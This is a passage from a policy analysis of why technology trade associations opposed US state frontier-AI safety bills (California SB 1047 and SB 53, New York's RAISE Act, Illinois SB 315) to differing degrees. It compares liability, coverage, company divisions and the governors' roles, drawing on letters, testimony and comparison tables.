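Illinois provides the reverse case with SB 315, by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, which requires annual audits but creates no liability for harm. Most of the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from SB 53, but the 72-hour reporting deadline and the maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, come from New York. Only the attorney general can seek those penalties. The act gives victims no new right to sue and doesn't change their existing rights. A May 2026 amendment clarified that it created no civil liability, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

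The audit requirement sets the Illinois act apart. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with appropriate redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York law has a similar requirement.

OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of SB 315, but the associations did not support it. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a Senate committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 the next day. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously on 27 May. NetChoice and CCIA then asked Governor JB Pritzker for a veto. The NYU Stern center names Chamber of Progress as another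 opponent. Pritzker signed the bill in early July.

In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA objected only to the audits. Megan Stokes, its state policy director, wrote that there were no recognised standards, licences or oversight for AI auditors. She wanted Illinois to study whether such a system was feasible before requiring audits, and gave Virginia as a model. NetChoice made the same case in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026). As a fallback, it suggested that the governor delete only the audit clause through an amendatory veto, which returns a bill with specific changes. Neither letter contains the word "liability".

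The strongest evidence against the liability explanation is that two associations asked a governor to reject a bill that created no liability for harm. The bill's largest fine was $3 million per violation, which is not a rare and ruinous loss.

A broader version of the explanation could still hold. Perhaps companies fear not knowing in advance whether they have complied, and "generally accepted auditing standards" leave them as uncertain as "reasonable care" does. Bos came close to this argument when she wrote that companies can't comply with standards that don't exist.

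However, the audits involve less guesswork than the associations suggested. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework, not whether the model is safe. The state can fine a developer for failing to have an audit, but a critical audit report isn't itself a violation of the act. Such a report might still reveal a violation that the state could fine. The developer also has to publish the report, so a victim's lawyer could quote it in an ordinary tort case. Audits may therefore indirectly increase a company's exposure to liability, though neither CCIA nor NetChoice made this argument to Pritzker.

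Some evidence from Illinois supports the explanation. In their veto requests, CCIA and NetChoice did not object to the safety frameworks, the risk summaries or the deadlines for reporting incidents, which suggests that they could tolerate disclosure. In testimony a week earlier, NetChoice (2026) had objected more broadly, also criticizing terms such as "meaningful human oversight" as too vague. But by then the companies already had to meet similar duties in California and would soon have to in New York, so removing them in Illinois would have saved very little.

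### What the associations call liability

The associations often use the word "liability" loosely. CalChamber's coalition said SB 1047 would make developers "automatically liable", although the bill required proof of carelessness. TechNet interpreted a bill as imposing strict liability when it only removed a defence. CCIA used "liability" to refer to New York's capped fines.

CTA (2026) complained on 22 May that Illinois's SB 315 didn't clearly address liability when downstream users modify a model. CTA may have meant responsibility for the bill's reporting duties, but if it meant damages, the bill left that question to existing law. SB 316, a separate Illinois bill on companion chatbots, had a clause preserving existing product liability law, which NetChoice (2026) said exposed companies to "unlimited liability". SB 315 also preserves existing remedies, but Bos did not object to that in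 her letter to Pritzker.

The associations exaggerate how severe the liability is, but they mostly use the word "liability" when a company might have to answer for something it couldn't foresee or control. They apparently don't use it for every duty that a state can enforce. CCIA and NetChoice didn't use the word in their veto requests on SB 315, even though the bill had penalties and Bos complained about them.

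This suggests a narrower explanation than liability for harm, which is that the associations may object most to responsibility for other people's acts, whether a state imposes it through damages, a fine or a duty to report. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed both contained a lot of it. SB 53 contains a little, because it is unclear how the bill treats incidents with modified copies, and the coalition asked Wiener to remove that too. According to its sponsor, AB 316 stopped attracting opposition once it was clear that developers could still blame others. But this explanation doesn't cover the Illinois audits, which concern only the developer's own conduct.

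CCIA's response to the chatbot bill, SB 316, doesn't fit either explanation very well. The bill let individuals sue, yet CCIA's position in *SB 316* (2026) was only "oppose unless amended". Two weeks later CCIA asked for a veto of SB 315, under which individuals can't sue. The difference may only reflect timing, because SB 316 was still in committee and CCIA could hope to change it.

### How far six texts can settle the question

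The table sets the features that might have provoked the associations against what they did.

| Text | Liability for harm | Deployment ban | Annual audits | Associations' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all opposed outright; at least four veto requests |
| RAISE as passed | Fines but no damages | Yes | No | Outright opposition; three associations wanted a veto |
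| SB 53 | No | No | No | Five opposed outright, four conditionally; two reportedly wanted a veto |
| RAISE as enacted | No | No | No | Tech:NYC welcomed it |
| AB 316 | Removes one defence | No | No | Three opposed it in May, two in June; no known veto request |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Yes | Two veto requests; criticism from three other associations |

CCIA signed the coalition's veto request on SB 1047, asked for vetoes of the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, and reportedly wanted one for SB 53. Chamber of Progress also opposed all four bills. Whether a bill imposed liability for harm affected these two associations' complaints, but not whether they opposed it. Liability more plausibly explains why CalChamber and TechNet opposed SB 1047 and AB 316 outright but SB 53 only conditionally.

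Associations may instead fight any bill that goes beyond disclosure, which would fit the table equally well. SB 1047 combined liability, a deployment ban and audits, so its opponents' behaviour can't show which provision mattered most. The six texts also aren't independent cases, because legislators copied from one another and, by 2026, the associations were judging each new bill against laws their members already had to obey.

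The comparison rules out the claim that only liability for harm leads associations to seek a veto, because Illinois SB 315 is a counterexample. It can't show whether CalChamber and TechNet would have softened their position on SB 1047 if Wiener had removed the liability and kept the audits and the deployment ban. A better test would be a bill that created substantial liability for harm and little else. Munis reports that Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase AI developers' liability. The associations' letters on those bills would be more informative than their letters on AB 316.

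## Whether narrower coverage and divisions among AI companies explain the difference

Fear of liability may explain why CalChamber and TechNet took a softer line on SB 53, but it explains less well why so many of their 2024 allies did not join them. The later bills may have threatened fewer businesses. The largest AI companies may also no longer have agreed on whether to fight, or may have had little to lose because they already did much of what SB 53 requires.

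### The businesses at risk

SB 1047 would have put duties on very few developers. Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024 that no public model was yet large enough for the bill to cover. SB 53's main duties also fall on a handful of companies. The bills differ most in how they treat a start-up that spends more than $100 million training a model but earns less than $500 million a year.

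Opponents of SB 1047 could still speak for thousands of businesses, because they argued that its effects would spread. In its floor alert, CalChamber predicted that the impact would "flow downstream" to everyone who used the models. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that state revenue could suffer if even a few of them left. Almost none of these start-ups would have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover. The association also relied on an old version of the bill. It quoted the test of whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, which Wiener had already replaced.

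This argument is much harder to make against SB 53, which doesn't ban releases or make developers pay damages when strangers misuse their models. A company that builds on a free model has little reason to fear that SB 53 will make such models unavailable.

Fortune (2024) reported in July that SB 1047's critics included large technology companies, investors, open-source groups, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the investor Y Combinator, according to Local News Matters. Ghaffary (2024) found that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Few of these critics are known to have opposed SB 53.

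| Group | Against SB 1047 | Against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | NVCA, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Andreessen Horowitz, in public comments |
| Start-ups | Over 130 founders in one letter | American Innovators Network, after the signing |
| Open-source groups | AI Alliance | None known |
| Academics | Li, Ng and many others | None known |
| Local business groups | Los Angeles and San Diego chambers, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Los Angeles County Business Federation |
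| Small-business groups | National Federation of Independent Business, Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses | None known |
| Members of Congress | Pelosi, Lofgren, Khanna | None known |

The small-business groups are the best evidence that narrower coverage explains the difference. Their only interest in frontier models was as a source of cheap tools, and they dropped out when those tools were no longer threatened. But the 2024 list also included the Flasher Barricade Association, which suggests that some groups signed as a favour to CalChamber. CalChamber may have asked fewer groups to sign in 2025.

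The academics had other reasons to be quiet. Li was one of three leaders of the research group that Newsom set up after his veto, and SB 53 was supposed to carry out its recommendations. The best-known academics were also less detached from the industry than the associations implied. Maginative's *California's AI regulation bill heads to Assembly vote after major amendments* reports that Li also led a billion-dollar AI company and that Ng was chief executive of two others. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

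American Innovators Network, the start-up lobby backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was fairly mild about SB 53. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the group's director said that it shared the bill's aim of making AI more transparent, but worried that other states would pass their own versions. She didn't claim that SB 53 itself placed heavy duties on start-ups.

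The group had been much harsher about the RAISE Act as passed. On its campaign page, American Innovators Network warned that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the act counted a company's lifetime spending on computing, and that the act would also reach distilled models that cost only $5 million. This was a large exaggeration, since a $5 million distilled model didn't bring a company under the act unless the company had also passed the $100 million threshold, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. Still, the group fought the bill with a cost test and was polite about the one with a revenue test, as one would expect if coverage mattered to it.

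The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open-source AI, is harder to interpret. In 2024 it wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047 because of the burden on open-source developers. It has no known position on SB 53, but it opposed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Late that year a group of technology companies and universities paid for advertisements against the act. Field (2025) estimated in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed could both have made open-weight developers liable for misuse by outsiders. The Alliance's record therefore fits the liability explanation at least as well as the coverage one.

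Narrower coverage explains little of the trade associations' behaviour. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn far more than $500 million, so the revenue test didn't help them. Dropping the cloud rules did help Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But SB 53 gained outright opponents in the summer of 2025 even as Wiener was raising the revenue threshold.

### The dispute over the revenue threshold

Narrower coverage does not seem to have won over CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA. They objected that the revenue threshold left out small developers of risky models, such as DeepSeek. In their September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, they called this objection "consistent with our position in SB 1047".

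That is partly true. In a floor alert in August 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous, CalChamber's coalition complained that SB 1047 equated size with risk and would leave cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". But in the same alert, under a large heading, it also objected that the bill was "not limited to large developers". A year later, three of the coalition's members objected that SB 53 concentrated on large developers.

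The two complaints don't strictly contradict each other. A law could cover a start-up that trains a dangerous model and exempt one that uses somebody else's. But a small developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law applied, and NVCA had argued in 2024 that small teams couldn't absorb costs like these. In September 2025 the three associations didn't explain how a small developer would know that its model was risky enough to be covered, or which duties it should then have.

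DeepSeek was also a weak example. Removing the revenue test would have brought the company under SB 53 only if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Even then, California might have struggled to enforce the law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom on 11 August that companies operating in China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws".

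Other opponents of the bill wanted small developers left alone. Chamber of Progress thought the paperwork would burden start-ups. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, who said that the law "risks squeezing out startups" and would entrench the biggest companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Nolan that such worries were "overblown", since a tiny start-up can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. McCune's complaint is also odd because the full set of duties applies only to the companies he thought the law would entrench.

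Critics had also accused SB 1047 of protecting large companies. The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asks whether those critics would withdraw that accusation, given that OpenAI opposed the bill. The question is fair, but a company might well give up an advantage over its rivals to avoid a billion-dollar legal claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of TechNet, disagreed with TechNet about the threshold. OpenAI's Lehane asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear". Within about a month of that request, TechNet asked Wiener to cover small developers. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 was right to exempt smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models.

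A large developer that will have to comply anyway benefits from a rule that covers everybody, because its smaller rivals then bear the same costs, while start-ups and their investors benefit from an exemption. CalChamber may have had another interest, because Newsom's researchers had warned that a revenue test could cover big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI, and CalChamber represents many such companies. But SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, so a bank or retailer would have no duties under it unless it trained one.

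The associations may not have expected to win this point. Governor Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the most expensive models, and his researchers had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, so the associations could quote both against Wiener. If Wiener had conceded the point, start-ups would also have had a reason to fight the bill again. There is no evidence that the associations planned this.

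Committee staff listed the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed "opposition concerns", though the coalition wanted the opposite. Wiener was probably responding to advocates for start-ups.

### What the largest developers said

The companies' own positions changed more between 2024 and 2025 than those of their associations did.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
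| Anthropic | Offered support if amended, then gave it cautiously | Supported it | Supported it at signing |
| OpenAI | Silent at first, then opposed | Didn't endorse it; welcomed the law once signed | Supported it at signing |
| Google | Opposed | No public position | Lobbied on it; position unknown |
| Meta | Opposed | No known public position until it was signed, then favourable | Lobbied on it; position unknown |
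| Microsoft | Officially neutral | None known | None known |

Meta wrote to California lawmakers in 2024 that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation", and Google wrote that the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Microsoft also sent a long letter, and that the technology giants had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. However, a Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was neutral and would prefer a national law. OpenAI took no public position until August 2024, when it opposed the bill and said that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government.

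In July 2025, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for their views on SB 53. Most of the industry's executives then stayed neutral in public, according to a newsletter from the advocacy group Project Liberty. That September, a Meta spokesperson wouldn't tell ArcaMax whether the company opposed any of the bills on Newsom's desk. Meta had spent $219,800 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but the figure isn't broken down by bill. The committee's vice chair wondered at the September hearing why the large platforms had taken no position.

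Reports conflict on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 53. GovTech called them two of the bill's most vocal opponents. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, reports that neither opposed it publicly. Politico's version is more convincing, at least about public statements. In the August letter, Lehane never mentioned SB 53 by name or asked for a veto. OpenAI did bargain over the bill's terms. It proposed counting the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as compliance, which would have exempted the company from much of the bill.

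KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, by contrast, overstated industry support when it reported that other AI developers "got behind Wiener's effort" this time. Its example was Meta, whose spokesperson called the law "a positive step" only after Newsom had signed it. Companies have good reason to be polite about a new law they must obey, so such praise may not mean they supported the bill. The same caution applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which IAPP reported had expressed support for the RAISE Act once Hochul had settled the final text.

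These positions don't support the idea that the associations softened because the companies had become more divided. The companies were more openly divided in 2024, when Anthropic was trying to fix SB 1047 while Google and Meta were trying to stop it. In 2025 their public positions ranged only from support to silence. The bigger change was that none of the five was now clearly campaigning in public to defeat the bill.

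### How much of SB 53 was already normal practice

Anthropic explained its support by telling the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic published a policy on how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models become more capable, and a system card for its models. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Sen. Scott Wiener's office likewise described the bill as putting into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lehane told Newsom that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

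A law requiring these documents places little extra burden on a company that already writes them, and the company may even benefit. Committee staff noted that existing model cards varied widely in detail, so the developers that had published least would have the most work to do to comply. Anthropic warned that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

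SB 53 does add some new burdens, namely incident reports, confidential risk summaries, whistleblower protections and fines for broken promises. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, considered the penalties weak even compared with those in the European Union's AI Act.

The coalition objected to all of these additions in September, but it didn't ask Wiener to drop the safety frameworks or the reports on new models. Companies' existing practices therefore predict quite well which clauses the associations opposed. They can also explain why the associations didn't oppose SB 1047's publication duties in 2024, since many of CalChamber's members had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

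The existing-practice explanation overlaps with the liability explanation. No company voluntarily promises to pay unlimited damages, so a bill that imposes them also goes beyond existing practice. We can separate the two explanations only by looking at new duties that carry no large financial risk, such as Illinois's annual audits. Two associations asked for a veto because of those audits, which fits the existing-practice explanation better.

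### How associations act when their members differ

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the classic account of why companies find it hard to lobby together. If an industry defeats a costly rule, every company benefits, including those that did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group can overcome this problem more easily, because one large member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. A large group usually has to offer members something outsiders can't get. A trade association might offer legal advice or access to officials, which helps explain why companies stay in associations they disagree with.

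Olson's theory gives reason to doubt that narrower coverage explains the difference. A few companies that each face a substantial cost should find it easier to organise than hundreds that each face a small one, so narrowing a bill to the largest developers need not weaken their opposition. The theory makes it harder to explain why so many start-ups opposed SB 1047. Y Combinator probably made it easy for them to organise, since it already had ties to many founders and adding a signature takes almost no effort.

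In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, the political scientist Meckling (2015) models a company's choice between fighting a rule and bargaining over it. The choice depends on whether the company expects to gain or lose from the rule and how strong it thinks the pressure for regulation is. A company that expects to lose will fight the rule if the pressure is weak. If the pressure is strong, it will hedge by accepting that some rule is coming and trying to lower its cost. A company that expects to gain may support the rule or stay out of the argument. Meckling developed the model from how companies behaved while the European Union was creating its carbon market.

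The "oppose unless amended" position that CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA took on SB 53 looks a lot like hedging. They thanked Wiener, kept talking to him and asked for changes that would reduce their members' costs or spread them to competitors. But BSA and Chamber of Progress faced the same pressure for regulation and opposed the bill outright. CCIA also reportedly asked for a veto in the end. That could still be consistent with hedging, since nobody could amend the bill by then, but if both bargaining and requesting a veto fit the theory, CCIA's actions do little to test it.

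In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos describes divisions inside trade associations over federal limits on methane from the American oil and gas industry. Under President Obama, a few companies privately wanted the limits, but none said so in public. One executive explained that a company doesn't want "one issue" to damage its influence on other issues. Under President Trump, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation, while their trade associations almost unanimously supported getting rid of it. By then some of the companies had already cut their emissions, and investors were pressing them to do more. Another executive said the dispute almost broke up the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association. The institute came to support regulation under President Biden.

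Anthropic resembles the companies that broke ranks, because it already did most of what the bill required and had a reputation for caution to protect. TechNet's conditional position could therefore be a compromise that let Anthropic and more hostile members stay in the same association. But Anthropic's public support can't have caused that position, because it came later. TechNet had taken its position by July 2025, and Anthropic's letter of support mentions the confidential risk summaries, which Wiener added after that. Anthropic may still have argued for a softer line in private earlier.

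Divided membership doesn't explain the other associations' choices either. The Insights Association also chose "oppose unless amended", though few market researchers are likely to train frontier models. BSA opposed SB 53 outright, though its members OpenAI and Microsoft had not publicly opposed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose board includes Google and Meta, also opposed the bill outright.

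Drahos assumes that a silent company shares its trade association's public position, either sincerely or to avoid conflict. This assumption doesn't work for Google on SB 53, because Google belongs to two associations that opposed the bill conditionally and one that opposed it outright. Google may have shared either position, or it may have been content to let several associations try different approaches.

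### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A disclosure bill that covered small start-ups but created no liability would be a good test. If investors and founders opposed it in the same numbers as in 2024, narrower coverage was probably the main reason they stayed away from SB 53. A second test would be a bill that made only companies with over $500 million in revenue pay damages. If the associations opposed that bill outright and the start-ups ignored it, liability would better explain the associations' position, and coverage would better explain that of their allies. The evidence so far suggests this, but no state has passed either kind of bill.

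Illinois provides a partial test of whether divided members restrain an association. OpenAI and Anthropic, TechNet's two best-known AI members, supported SB 315, and TechNet, unlike CCIA and NetChoice, isn't known to have asked for a veto. TechNet also seems to have been milder than CCIA about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both observations are consistent with the two companies holding TechNet back. But TechNet may have sent a veto request that nobody published, and its absence in New York could be because it has no office in the state.

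Internal records would be more useful than any of this. Drahos interviewed 71 people in confidence, including company executives and trade association officials, and read thousands of pages of internal documents released by a congressional inquiry. Nobody has published anything similar about TechNet or CalChamber. The most valuable documents would be the drafts of the coalition's letter of 12 July 2025, with the members' comments. If Anthropic or OpenAI had asked for a softer position, that would support the idea that members were divided. If several members had written that they could accept the bill because it contained no damages clause, that would be direct evidence for the liability explanation.

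## Whether the governor's role and competing bills explain the difference

Both California bills went to Governor Gavin Newsom, but the associations had much better reason to hope he would veto SB 1047 than SB 53. They may have fought SB 53 less hard because they expected to lose. They also had other AI bills to fight in 2025, some of which would have affected many more of their members.

### The 2024 veto

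In May 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047, Newsom warned at an event in Berkeley that California could put itself in a perilous position "if we over-regulate". The coalition quoted the remark back to him that September in CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024).

Newsom (2024) returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. He agreed with the coalition that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its danger, and he complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he rejected the coalition's arguments that the threats didn't appear imminent and that the federal government should deal with them. He said that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

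The governor didn't mention developers' liability in his message, although the coalition had listed it first among its objections. He may have had reasons he didn't give, but the message is not evidence that the liability argument persuaded him.

Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. His criticism had merit, because Newsom signed SB 53 even though it has some of the same faults he found in SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models trained with very large computing power, and its duties don't depend on how people use the models. SB 53's lighter duties probably explain Newsom's change of mind better than his stated objections to SB 1047 do. It also helped that Wiener had drawn on advice from experts Newsom had chosen.

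### What the working group recommended

Newsom announced the expert group on the day of the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) named the group's leaders as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024), so the associations could hardly dismiss the group as hostile to the industry.

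The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter of them from industry. It published the final version that June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

The group began with how little developers disclose. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for disclosing what they do about those risks, and 15 percent for disclosing how people use their models. The group wanted more public information on all three, and on training data, security and testing before release. It argued that much of this would cost companies little because they already produce it for their own use.

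Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone can't fully understand their models' risks, and that independent evaluators are more numerous, more varied and free of commercial ties. But companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so the group favoured a safe harbour, or legal protection, for outside researchers who test models in the public interest.

It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. It advised the state to start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and add to it later, because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many trivial reports that officials could miss the important ones.

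The group was wary of relying on any single threshold. Developers can estimate computing power before they train a model, which makes it an easy first filter, but it predicts risk poorly and the right cutoff changes quickly. A threshold based on company size can miss small developers of powerful models. The group thought the choice of threshold should depend on the purpose of the law, and that the state should be able to change both the number and the measure.

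The table compares these recommendations with SB 53.

| Subject | Working group | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Disclose how developers obtain it | Not covered |
| Safety and security practices | Disclose publicly | Large developers publish a framework |
| Testing before release | Disclose the tests and how independent the testers were | Large developers publish summaries |
| Use of models after release | Track it, partly through companies that host models | Not covered |
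| Outside evaluation | Expand it and protect independent researchers | No safe harbour and no compulsory audits |
| Incidents | Developers must report; users may | Developers must report; the public may |
| Thresholds | Match them to the law's purpose and keep them adaptable | Computing power, plus revenue for most duties; yearly advice to the legislature on changes |

The governor's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the bill's design. Newsom's expert group steered Wiener towards disclosure, and none of its eight key principles calls for liability for harm. Newsom was also more likely to sign a bill based on the group's advice. Either the bill's design or the better chance of his signature could have softened the opposition.

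### The coalition's offer

In its veto request, the CalChamber coalition told Newsom that it would "even support doing something similar" to the existing executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, through an executive order or a bill the next year. After the veto, CalChamber said it was ready to work with the legislature and Newsom on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models".

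The offer had become more specific by January 2025. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), CalChamber said it was open to "reasonable safety frameworks that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves", or to voluntary commitments. It also promised to take part in the working group's process. SB 53 makes voluntary commitments binding on model developers, so CalChamber could have opposed it outright without breaking its word.

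CalChamber had thanked Newsom for the veto, asked for laws informed by experts, and welcomed his plan to consult some. Refusing to discuss a bill based on those experts' report would still have been awkward, because CalChamber would have looked as though it had never meant to accept any law. It also needed Newsom's goodwill on other bills.

The positions on SB 53 fit this explanation quite well. All four conditional opponents had signed the September 2024 letter that contained the offer. Of the five outright opponents, only Silicon Valley Leadership Group had signed it. However, nine organisations are a small sample, and the four may simply have been in the habit of following CalChamber's lead. Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright despite the offer, and CCIA reportedly requested a veto.

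### How both sides used the report

Supporters of SB 53 treated the working group's report as an endorsement. Encode (2025) and its allies told Newsom that the bill they backed was based on the group's recommendations. Anthropic quoted "trust but verify" in the letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, and contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But Wiener had just removed the independent audits, which would have provided much of the verification. Committee staff acknowledged that the audits were consistent with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

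CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet quoted the report to argue against the revenue threshold but left out an earlier passage, in which the group wrote that such a threshold may be appropriate if a law is meant to shield start-ups. Wiener gave the committee that reason, saying he didn't want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

The associations stretched the report further on confidentiality. They objected to giving the state government summaries of the risks from internally used models, and claimed that the group had warned against "this level of disclosure". But the passage they quoted is about disclosing specific vulnerabilities before anyone has had a chance to fix them. Elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if officials kept it secure. On modified models,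 the associations had more support from the report, since the group considered it essential for lawmakers to address them.

Relying on the report made it harder for the three associations to argue that California should not regulate frontier models. In September they asked Wiener to improve SB 53 by bringing it closer to the group's findings.

### Whether a veto campaign was worth the effort

Newsom's staff helped negotiate the final text. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before amending the bill on the Assembly floor. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the administration and others "to address good faith concerns about large developers". The transcript published by CalMatters doesn't show who asked for which change, so it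 doesn't establish whether the administration or the industry wanted the audits removed.

The associations' lobbyists, who were at the same hearing, would have understood that a governor is unlikely to veto a text his own staff has negotiated. Newsom gave a stronger hint on 24 September, when he said at an event in New York that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). His office wouldn't say which bill he meant, but it was probably SB 53. When he signed that bill five days later, he said that "this legislation strikes that balance" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

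If Newsom was likely to sign the bill, that would explain why the associations said so little at the September hearing and why so few of them are known to have requested a veto. CCIA and Chamber of Progress reportedly requested one anyway, but sending a letter takes little effort. Recruiting members of Congress or buying advertisements takes much more, and there was little point if Newsom had already decided.

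The governor's role is a weaker explanation for the positions the associations took in July. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA sent their conditional letter on 12 July, almost two months before the last amendments. They could see that Wiener was following the working group's advice, but they couldn't yet know that Newsom would accept the result. In New York, Governor Hochul's intentions were unclear in June 2025, long before she rewrote the RAISE Act, and CCIA asked for a veto within a week of the Senate vote.

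Whether Newsom would sign a bill also depended on its text. He was presumably more willing to sign SB 53 because it had no damages clause or deployment ban. If Wiener had reintroduced SB 1047 unchanged, the associations would have had good reason to expect a second veto, and to campaign for one. Liability could therefore have affected how hard they campaigned by changing what they expected Newsom to do, even if they had disliked the two bills equally.

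### Automated decisions and children's chatbots

The associations also opposed three other AI bills in Sacramento in 2025. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered automated decision systems, software that makes or assists decisions about matters such as jobs, credit, housing and health care. Developers would have to evaluate their systems for discrimination, with independent audits starting in 2030. Businesses that used the systems would have to notify the people affected and let them correct errors and appeal.

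CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 13 August, had 23 signatories, including insurers, staffing agencies, building contractors and the College Board. CalChamber labelled the bill a "cost driver" to warn legislators that it would raise costs. The signatories argued that the bill covered every industry, including businesses with a single employee, and might apply to a company that used calendar software to decide whether it could offer someone an appointment. By comparison, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies subject to SB 53: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

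AB 1018's maximum penalty was $25,000 per violation, a fortieth of SB 53's. But the signatories feared that courts might count a separate violation for each person affected. A staffing agency that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could then owe up to $25 million. The signatories said they appreciated that the bill had no private right of action, but they still complained about liability, meaning fines for errors that hadn't harmed anyone.

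SB 7 dealt with automated decisions in employment. After Newsom vetoed it, CalChamber credited a "broad, diverse coalition" of opponents but didn't say how many. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee voted on SB 7 and SB 53 on the same day in July. Its Republican vice chair, Diane Dixon, voted against SB 7 and for SB 53. Carl DeMaio, another Republican, voted against SB 7 but withheld his vote on SB 53. These votes suggest that some legislators sympathetic to business disliked SB 7 more than SB 53, though they don't show how hard the associations lobbied them.

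AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for children. On behalf of five organisations, including CalChamber and TechNet, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025) asked Newsom to veto the bill. The organisations warned that its definitions might cover "effectively all chatbots" and objected to letting private individuals sue.

They also estimated that the bill could cost the state up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. To reach that figure, they assumed that AI would otherwise raise California's output by 15 percent and that the bill would eliminate the whole gain. The second assumption is implausible for a bill about children's chatbots. Their more cautious estimate was $44 million a year if 2,000 jobs left the state.

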